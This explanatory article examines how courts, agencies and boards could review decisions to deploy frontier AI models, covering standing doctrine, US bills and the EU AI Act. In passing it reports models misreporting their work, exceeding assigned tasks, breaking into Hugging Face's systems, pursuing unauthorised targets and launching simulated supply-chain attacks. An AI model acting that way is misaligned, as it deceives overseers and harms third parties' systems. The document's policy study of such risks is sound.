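# Judicial-style review of decisions to deploy frontier AI

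## What a deployment decision is and what reviewing it means

In judicial-style review of AI deployment, a court, tribunal or independent board examines someone else's decision about whether and how to use a powerful AI model. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A deployment decision is a choice to use such a model inside the company that developed it, release it, widen or narrow access to it, or withdraw it. Companies make nearly all of these decisions, and governments occasionally make one. Some bills of 2026 would give outside bodies a say in them.

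Courts have long reviewed official decisions about medicines, aircraft and power stations, so most of the legal ideas are old. They fit frontier AI awkwardly because the developer writes most of the safety rules, runs most of the tests, and may replace the product within weeks.

### How a model reaches its users

To train a model, a developer adjusts its internal numerical values, first by having it predict text and later by rewarding it for doing tasks well. During and after training, staff and outside testers evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves. The developer then makes the model available to employees for their own work, then to selected customers, and finally to the public.

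OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, the company relies mostly on containment, and it no longer gives frontier models a live internet connection while they train. It tightened these rules after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

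Allowing internal use of a model should count as a deployment decision because a model with access to company systems can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, released in September 2026. The evaluation tests whether the model acts as its developers intend, and it could block internal use altogether.

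Releasing a model to outsiders involves several decisions about who gets which functions and when, and a challenger might object to only one of them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers got it over the next days. The most advanced cybersecurity functions went only to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains this restriction: with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which met the company's "Critical" threshold.

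Access can also shrink after release, and a government may make that decision. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 in June 2026, citing reports that users could override its guardrails. The order barred access by foreign nationals and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

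Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. The company's November 2026 account is less definite, stating that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, so it is unclear how many are. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

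Developers document these decisions in system cards and risk reports. Judging by OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a system card is a detailed report of the work a developer did to understand and reduce a model's risks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, internal use, safeguards, and the model's biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. A risk report gives a developer's overall assessment of the dangers from its models, and doesn't have to coincide with a launch.

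A safety case is more ambitious. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has an objective (say, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below a stated level), arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which they no longer hold. The developer writes it, and someone inside or outside the company reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is persuasive. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work. Still, they have one clear advantage over system cards, because a reviewer can examine each step of the argument to see which one fails. OpenAI says it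 has introduced safety cases into its own process.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used external tools when that was unsafe. The decision was not easy on the merits, because the model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against obedience to limits.

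Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a finding from the system card that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market. The release may still have been justified. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 mainly because it strayed beyond assigned tasks, and the card reports that the new model matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But a shelved model normally has no system card, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6.1.

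Judging from the published rules, apparently no one could have forced OpenAI to explain its decision. Everyone with a role in its procedure sits inside the company or on the board of the foundation that controls it. The executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI set up a voluntary government preview of new models and, as HSF Kramer note, expressly created no licence or permit requirement. No agency therefore had to approve the launch, and none had a decision of its own to defend. A shareholder or a customer with a contract might have sued over money, but the case would have been mainly about what OpenAI owed that person, with the model's safety a side issue at most. In the case of Fable 5, by contrast, a government had acted, and Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, went to court over its loss of access.

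If OpenAI made a mistake, it was being too cautious. But the same people following the same procedure could have chosen to release the model.

### Four kinds of review

"Review" covers several quite different jobs. Suppose a town council refuses a café a licence to open past midnight.

In an appeal on the merits, a higher body decides whether the refusal was right, usually on the evidence the council had, and can substitute its own decision. Review of legality and process covers only whether the council had the power to refuse, followed the required steps, considered what the law told it to consider and gave reasons. The reviewer may therefore find a foolish refusal lawful or a sensible one unlawful. A tribunal making a fresh decision considers the case as if for the first time, perhaps with new evidence such as a noise survey done since the refusal. An advisory opinion is a recommendation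 that the council may ignore. The labels vary between countries (American "appeals" often reach only legal errors, while "merits review" in Australia usually means a fresh decision), so it is safer to ask what a reviewer may look at and what it may change.

In a merits appeal, the reviewer would have judged whether GPT-6.1's faults outweighed its usefulness. A tribunal deciding afresh could have ordered new tests. In a process review, the reviewer would have checked whether the advisory group saw the results and whether leadership acted on its advice, but such a review needs a law that makes the company's procedure binding. The US Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for process review, covers federal agencies and not private firms. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes company procedures binding to some extent, since it obliges large developers to follow the safety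 frameworks they publish and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties if they do not. Such penalties fall far short of a power to reopen a release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices align with that act and with the European Union's code of practice.

The only outside scrutiny OpenAI has invited is advisory. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms he quotes include no power to stop a release, and he argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

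### The terms courts use

*Standing* requires a challenger to have a sufficient stake in the dispute, either personal or conferred by law. A homeowner whose cellar floods because of a neighbour's new drain has standing, but a passer-by who thinks the drain is ugly does not.

*Ripeness* is the requirement that a dispute be developed enough to decide and not depend on events that may never happen. A tenant who suspects that the rent will go up next year has nothing for a judge to rule on until the landlord gives written notice of the increase.

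*Mootness* is the opposite problem, in which events end the dispute by removing what the challenger complained of. If a school readmits a suspended pupil before the hearing, the court usually has nothing left to order.

A *final decision* ends the decision-maker's process and has legal consequences. A council's letter refusing permission for an extension is a final decision, unlike a planning officer's remark that the extension looks too big.

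The *record* is the fixed set of documents, data and testimony that a decision-maker relied on, or that a reviewer uses to examine the decision. For example, when a student contests an exam grade, the panel reads the student's answers, the marking scheme and the examiner's notes. It does not consider a better essay that the student wrote the following week.

*Adjudication* means deciding a dispute about particular parties and facts, as when a parking tribunal decides whether one driver overstayed. *Rulemaking* means setting general requirements for future cases, usually after public comment, as when a council consults residents and then sets a two-hour parking limit for a street.

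### Which limits bind only courts

US federal courts draw several of these limits from Article III of the Constitution, which confines the courts to "cases" and "controversies". In 1793 the Supreme Court justices declined to answer questions about treaties and neutrality that Thomas Jefferson had sent on President Washington's behalf, and federal courts have refused to give advisory opinions ever since.

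One reason is the separation of powers. Judges who could reopen any policy at anyone's request would in effect be governing without having been elected. Another is that judges have no laboratory and hardly any research staff, so they depend on two opposed parties, each with something to lose, to find evidence and attack the other side's. Finally, hearing a hypothetical or moot dispute delays a live one.

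Standing, ripeness, mootness and the bar on advisory opinions bind federal courts, and Congress can loosen them only slightly. They do not bind every reviewer. Canada's Supreme Court and the highest court of Massachusetts both answer legal questions that their governments refer to them. The rules on final decisions and on the record come largely from statutes, which a legislature can rewrite. An agency board or an independent panel could let any resident complain, review a model before its launch, or finish a case about a withdrawn model to settle the principle. A company could give a panel the same freedom by contract.

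The constitutional reasons for these limits do not apply outside the courts, but the practical ones do. A board open to everybody still has limited time, and it will need its own technical staff if complainants lack the means to test the developer's evidence. A government board must also give the company fair notice and a hearing before restricting its product. If the loser challenges the board's ruling in federal court, the court's own limits apply again. A company ordered to pause a release will nearly always have standing there, but a member of the public whose complaint the board rejected may not, so most appeals could end up coming from companies.

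### Why frontier AI is a hard case

The feared harm is hard for any reviewer to deal with because it may affect everyone, it has not happened yet, and the developer has most of the relevant facts.

An example from Buhl and colleagues illustrates the first two. In their sketch of a safety case, a risk is unacceptable if a system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. At that threshold, with exactly 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is one death every ten thousand years across the whole population. A regulator can use such a number, but it is of very little use to someone who has to show a court a personal and imminent injury, even if the model does exceed the threshold.

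The third feature is visible in OpenAI's publications. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built tests of whether a model facing a very hard task would go after unauthorized targets. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had done so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Two days later, its launch announcement gave 48% for Sol and again zero for Astra, on what looks like the same test or a closely related one. The difference in Sol's figures may reflect a different set of tasks or a corrected count, but an outsider has no way to find out. The reason for it would be an early question in a hearing about whether Astra was safe enough.

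Outside testers can fill part of the gap. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on), while OpenAI's tests had shown Astra to be better at staying within its permitted scope. Both results can be true because the tests differed. But checking the developer's account through such testing requires access to the model, and an ordinary complainant would have only what the developer and its chosen testers had published.

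## Choosing the decision to review and the body that reviews it

Four kinds of decision about a frontier model could be open to challenge: the company's choice to release it, a government order restricting it, a government approval, and a government's failure to step in. Lawmakers who choose among these also decide, in effect, who will go to court, because companies contest restrictions, while people who fear a model want to contest approvals and inaction.

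### What a challenger can attack

A court reviewing a company's decision normally asks whether the company broke a law or a duty to someone, not whether the decision was sensible. That can still lead to drastic orders. Eight states suing OpenAI want a court to bar further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A legislature can widen the inquiry, as California did by making companies' published safety frameworks binding. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would do the same nationally and require the framework to cover how a developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

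A government order is the easiest of the four to review, because an identifiable official has changed what the company may lawfully do and the company has obvious losses. The June export directive that took Fable 5 offline was such an order. An approval also changes what the company may do, but the company has no reason to challenge it, so any challenge has to come from a rival or the public. Inaction is the hardest to review, because there may be no document, no stated reasons and no date of decision.

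### Why courts rarely review inaction

The leading American case on an agency's refusal to enforce the law is Heckler v. Chaney (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of the drugs, arguing that nobody had shown them to be safe and effective for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency can judge better than a court whether its limited staff would be better used elsewhere and whether it would win. An agency that declines to act also uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. The Court compared such an agency to a prosecutor who decides not to charge a suspect.

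Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model could soon help attackers shut down a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary "may" then issue an emergency order but has no duty to do so, or even to respond. A resident who sued over the Secretary's silence would have to overcome the Heckler presumption before any judge considered the warning.

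Congress can rebut the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court also left open cases where an agency wrongly thinks it has no jurisdiction or has in effect abandoned its statutory duties. An older law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, goes further. Section 13 lets the Secretary of Labor ask a judge to stop an imminent danger at a workplace, and if the Secretary arbitrarily fails to ask, a worker who may be injured can sue to make the Secretary do so. The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent. Adding one would be a fairly modest change, since the judge would only decide whether the refusal was arbitrary, and the Secretary would still have to make the case for halting the model.

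### Why a voluntary test may leave nothing to appeal

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, explain that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests to decide which models the order covers.

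The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That disclaimer matters in court because of Bennett v. Spear (1997), in which Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts challenged a federal wildlife agency's opinion about how much water had to stay in certain reservoirs to protect endangered fish. The Supreme Court said that a decision is final if the agency has finished its process and the decision has legal consequences. The opinion was formally only advice to the agency that ran the reservoirs, but it was final because it changed the conditions under which that agency could lawfully harm the fish.

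A voluntary AI test seems to fail the second condition. NSA testers might find a model alarmingly good at breaking into software and ask the developer to hold it back for a month. The testers may well have finished deciding, but the developer would break no law by ignoring them. If the developer agrees to wait, the delay is legally its own choice, and a customer who wants the model has no government decision to contest.

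Critics from different political camps think the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, points out that two weeks after the Fable 5 directive, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that such an informal process may be worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would have to publish reasons and allow an appeal.

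They are probably right about the pressure. It is less clear that pressure counts under Bennett, which requires legal consequences, because fear of a future export order is a practical consequence. The Supreme Court was somewhat more generous in Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes (2016). It let a company challenge a formal finding that federal water law covered its land, partly because the opposite finding would have protected the company from government enforcement suits for five years. A developer could use that argument if passing the government's test brought some similar protection. Outsiders could not tell whether it did, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in August without publishing it.

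### Four designs compared

The table compares three American proposals with the European Union's AI Act, the only one of the four that is law. MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act, a House bill by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler. Anthropic's proposal is a private draft for members of Congress. Politico revealed it on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives its main terms.

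| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | American AI Security Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Department, by applying to a judge | Developer, by giving the NSA access | European Commission |
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of mass harm from listed causes | Imminent risk of mass harm from three causes | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | Breach of duties, or serious concern about EU-wide risk |
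| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one (renewable) | 72 hours for an evaluator's warning; no known limit for the judge | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None for the Commission's evaluation |
| If time runs out | The order lapses | The model stays available until a judge acts | The developer may deploy | The model stays available |
| Who can appeal, and where | Developer: a Commerce hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | Losing side, presumably to the federal appeals court in Washington | Presumably the developer, in federal court under general law | Provider: the EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice |

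### The FRONTIER Act puts the agency first

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that such a risk is present or impending, a provisional order can halt the model's release, internal use or development. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.

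The order takes effect on delivery. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing inside the Commerce Department, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. If the company waits until day 10, the decision could come as late as day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. If the Secretary hasn't ruled by then, no final order can follow, and the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. This gives the department a strong incentive to be punctual, but it also means that a dangerous model could return because of an administrative failure.

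A provisional order is expressly not a final decision, and until there is a final order, courts may review it only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, it seems no court would ever decide whether it was justified. OpenAI replaced the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra with a successor in seven weeks, so a 45-day halt could use up most of a model's commercial lead. After a final order, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days, and either side can appeal to the appeals court there. The halt continues during the litigation unless the district judge suspends it.

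The emergency section would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office highlights this limit. An order like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on such a risk. An official who cited another reason, such as keeping sensitive technology from foreigners, might still avoid the limit.

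### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

Anthropic would have a federal judge, rather than the Commerce Department, decide whether to suspend a model. Under the reported terms, developers would hire independent evaluators registered with the department, and could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the judge could halt internal use of a model as well as its public release.

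Commerce would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says the text would also require the head of the agency to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He says the judge would give that explanation no deference and would also have to consider the harm to the developer.

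The list of grounds for a halt can matter as much as the numbers. If testers found that a model was about to help someone make a nerve agent, Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act but apparently not under the reported terms of Anthropic's draft, which do not list chemical weapons. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June framework had four categories of risk. One of them, AI that speeds up AI development, is also missing from the reported grounds for a halt.

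Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that harms such as AI-powered fraud would not count at all. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft would regulate the company that wrote it. In thezvi's view, Anthropic has put its business interests ahead of safety. He adds that the Hugging Face break-in would not have met the threshold, because it caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. This last claim goes a little too far, because the test is the risk of such harm, and a small incident can be evidence of a large risk.

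A company spokesperson called the policies "sensible". Cimino replied that the threshold comes from California law and that companies would still be liable for smaller harms. He thinks a power to halt models needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also concedes that it is probably time to revisit the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act has the same figures, so a regulated company's self-interest can't fully explain them. But California is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it uses these numbers mainly to define which dangers a company must plan for and report on. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove that the same level of danger was imminent before a judge could stop anything. Critics have a stronger argument about the burden of proof, where Anthropic's draft is clearly more favourable to developers than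 the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, agrees that the shutdown power is weaker, though he calls the draft "pretty reasonable" overall and more than other leading AI companies have offered.

State courts are another point of dispute. Calvin reads the draft as stopping states from enforcing laws or court rulings that suspend a model, which would leave only the federal government able to halt one. Cimino says that the draft preserves state liability law and that Anthropic will revise the draft to clarify the states' role.

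### Permission first, and the European approach

The American AI Security Act would make government review a normal step before a model's release. Developers would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations in order to deploy the model. A recommendation with that effect would probably be a final decision, for much the same reason that the advice about the Oregon reservoirs was.

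If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, but it could leave the public with no decision to challenge. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to review electricity prices that had taken effect automatically after the energy commissioners split two to two, because in its view the commission had not acted. Congress later changed the law so that people could appeal after such a deadlock, and an AI bill could include the same rule from the start.

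In the European Union, a general-purpose model needs no approval before release, but the AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, investigate a model and intervene. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons for an alert, but the Commission need not act on it. The Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and then request that the provider reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect in August 2026. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

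The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission requests such a measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act at once and hear the provider afterwards. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also gives the provider a right to see its file, subject to other people's confidentiality and business secrets. The provider then has two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision, with a further appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The measure stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. A "request" is probably a binding act that can be challenged, because it is backed by the threat of a fine, though the Commission might argue otherwise.

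The EU treaties also allow a lawsuit over an institution's failure to act, once the challenger has called on the institution to act and waited two months. Ordinary citizens can rarely use this to overcome the Heckler problem, because the Commission has discretion over enforcement and the EU has strict rules on who may sue.

### Should a judge or an agency go first?

An agency can act very quickly, as the Fable 5 directive showed. A judge needs an application and some evidence, but American federal judges can grant a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the harm can't wait. Going to court might therefore add only a day or two. The longer delay would come from what Commerce had to prove at the outset, which by Calvin's account is a lot under Anthropic's draft. thezvi argues that the government should take a model down first and argue later, because some mistakes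 with frontier AI are irreversible. This is persuasive for a model that may be about to escape its developer's control, but less so for one that the public has used for months without trouble.

An agency should have more expertise than a court, since it can employ testers and keep them from one case to the next. A judge would rely heavily on the evaluator's report, and under Anthropic's draft the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Bullock warns that without government licensing, evaluators will compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license them, and Cimino says Anthropic is working on ways to stop companies from shopping around. But an agency's order may not reflect its expertise. The Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, and overrule the department's own head of AI security.

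The strongest argument for a judge is independence. Federal judges have life tenure, whereas the Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and, under the FRONTIER Act, would decide the first appeal against the Secretary's own order. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power if they didn't trust the president to use it responsibly. That worry has some basis. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic in February, four months before the export order, and the Center for American Progress sees a pattern of retaliation, although it allows that the export order may have been legitimate.

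A threatening phone call from the government may be enough to make a company delay a launch, and a judge cannot stop such a call as they could an unjustified order. To prevent this, a law would have to remove the other powers that make the threats credible. The FRONTIER Act does this in part. Anthropic's draft reportedly bars every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino says it does not replace export controls. If he is right, a government that expected to lose before a judge could instead use export controls, the power it used in June.

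Aviation law offers a way to combine the two. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a pilot or an airline immediately in an emergency. Within 48 hours, the pilot or airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body with its own technical staff, to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The order stays in force in the meantime. By comparison, 45 days without outside review looks hard to defend. A similar board for AI would need people who could understand a model's test results within days, and Congress would have to create it. In July the White House was considering an independent AI regulator modeled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

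### The bills after the midterm elections

None of the American proposals was law at the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined bill. The Democrats then won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

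The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Anthropic's proposal was still an early, private draft on 5 November, when the law firm Baker Botts described it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A new law would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the Democrats' majorities are well short of two-thirds.

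## Deciding who may bring a challenge

A court with full power over a deployment decision may never review it if nobody who objects is entitled to sue. US federal courts are most likely to turn away people who think a model endangers them along with everyone else.

### The federal test

The modern test comes from Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992). Conservation groups objected to a rule that let federal agencies fund projects abroad without considering the effect on endangered species. Two of their members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see threatened animals and hoped to go back. The Supreme Court held that a challenger needs a concrete and personal injury that has happened or is imminent. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury (causation), and a favourable ruling must be likely to remedy it (redressability). The two members did not meet this test because they had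 no definite plans to return.

The Court added that someone whom the government regulates directly will have little trouble with this test, but that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when the complaint is about how the government treats somebody else. A developer under an export order would therefore find it easier to establish standing than a resident who wants the government to restrict that developer. Causation adds to the resident's difficulty, because when a terrorist misuses a model, the victim's injury results from the terrorist's own choice as well as the company's decision to release it.

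Three later cases explain how the Court treats harm that has not happened yet. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that a new surveillance law would let the government intercept their calls to foreign clients and sources. The Court said a future injury must be "certainly impending", and it listed everything that had to happen first: officials would have to target those particular contacts, rely on this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' side of the call. Some plaintiffs had already paid for flights so that they could talk in person. The Court did not count that expense as an injury, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money in response to a fear. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, a standard that seems easier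 to meet, but it has never said how large the risk must be.

In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers and sent the files of 1,853 of them to businesses. Only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false label, because the risk to the others had never materialised. The Court left more room for people seeking an order to prevent future harm, as most AI challengers do, if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial. But it also held that Congress can't create an injury simply by declaring a breach of a statute to be one.

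FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024) is the most difficult of the three cases for campaign groups. Doctors opposed to abortion, and their associations, challenged Food and Drug Administration decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The doctors did not prescribe the drug. The associations argued that they had diverted money and staff from other work to study its risks and inform the public. The Court unanimously rejected that argument, writing that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning. It distinguished Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), in which a property company's lies to Black people about vacant flats had directly disrupted a fair-housing group's counselling service.

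An AI safety group that spends its budget studying a dangerous model looks much like the doctors' associations. A crisis helpline that has to close because AI agents flood it with calls would look more like the housing group.

### Suing over AI risk in federal court

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied these cases to AI risk. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer representing himself, asked for an order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had adequate safety measures. He called this a pause, not a ban, in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. One of his conditions was that OpenAI restore its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

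The judge found that Hunt's alleged harms to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture were speculative, pointing to each "could" and "may" in his complaint. She also found that the harms weren't personal, because they would affect him no differently from other residents despite his expertise in AI safety. Nor, in her view, would an order against OpenAI have solved the problem, because its competitors could have kept operating in Hawaii. Hunt relied on Massachusetts v. EPA (2007), where the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though the remedy would address only part of global warming. The judge replied that Congress had authorised that kind of challenge but nothing similar for AI.

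The judge let Hunt amend his complaint, but by October OpenAI was arguing that the new version had the same defects, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). In an earlier case about AI's dangers to humanity, Cousart v. OpenAI (2024), a California federal judge had told the plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting". The problem also arises in privacy cases. The legal blog Inside Class Actions draws the same lesson from Thele v. Google (July 2026), in which users said that Google's Gemini could have gleaned sensitive facts from their messages, and the court wanted to know what Gemini had actually done.

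In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they allege an unlawful pact to slow AI development, which they say reduces the value of their subscriptions. They may not be able to prove that the pact exists or that it made their subscriptions less valuable. But federal judges readily recognise losing money on a product as an injury, and also losing access to one, which was Legion's complaint about Fable 5. Subscribers who claim a small financial loss from slower AI development may therefore find it easier to establish standing in federal court than people who claim that fast development puts their lives at risk.

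The usual defence of this result is that widely shared grievances should be resolved through politics. In the mifepristone case, the Court accepted that perhaps nobody could sue over the agency's decisions, but said citizens could still take their objections to the president, Congress or the voters. This defence is reasonable when an accountable official made the decision, but weaker when a private company did, because voters can't remove the company's board and can only ask a legislature to act.

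### Combining many small risks

A large membership organisation can sometimes combine small risks into a likely injury. In NRDC v. EPA (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a federal rule allowing continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. One estimate put each person's lifetime risk of getting nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule at about 1 in 200,000. That would be hopeless for one plaintiff, but the group had about 490,000 members. Multiplying the two gives 490,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.45 expected cancers among them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is

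1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^490,000 ≈ 1 − e^−2.45 ≈ 0.91,

or about 91%. The federal appeals court in Washington inferred that two to four members would develop cancer, using a range of estimates, and found that the group had standing. (It then lost on the merits.)

The argument fails for a single catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills everybody. Either all 490,000 members die or none do, so adding members doesn't change the chance that at least one is harmed.

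| | Independent cancers | One disaster that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected number of members harmed | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Chance that at least one is harmed | About 91% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Number harmed if it happens | Probably a handful | All 490,000 |

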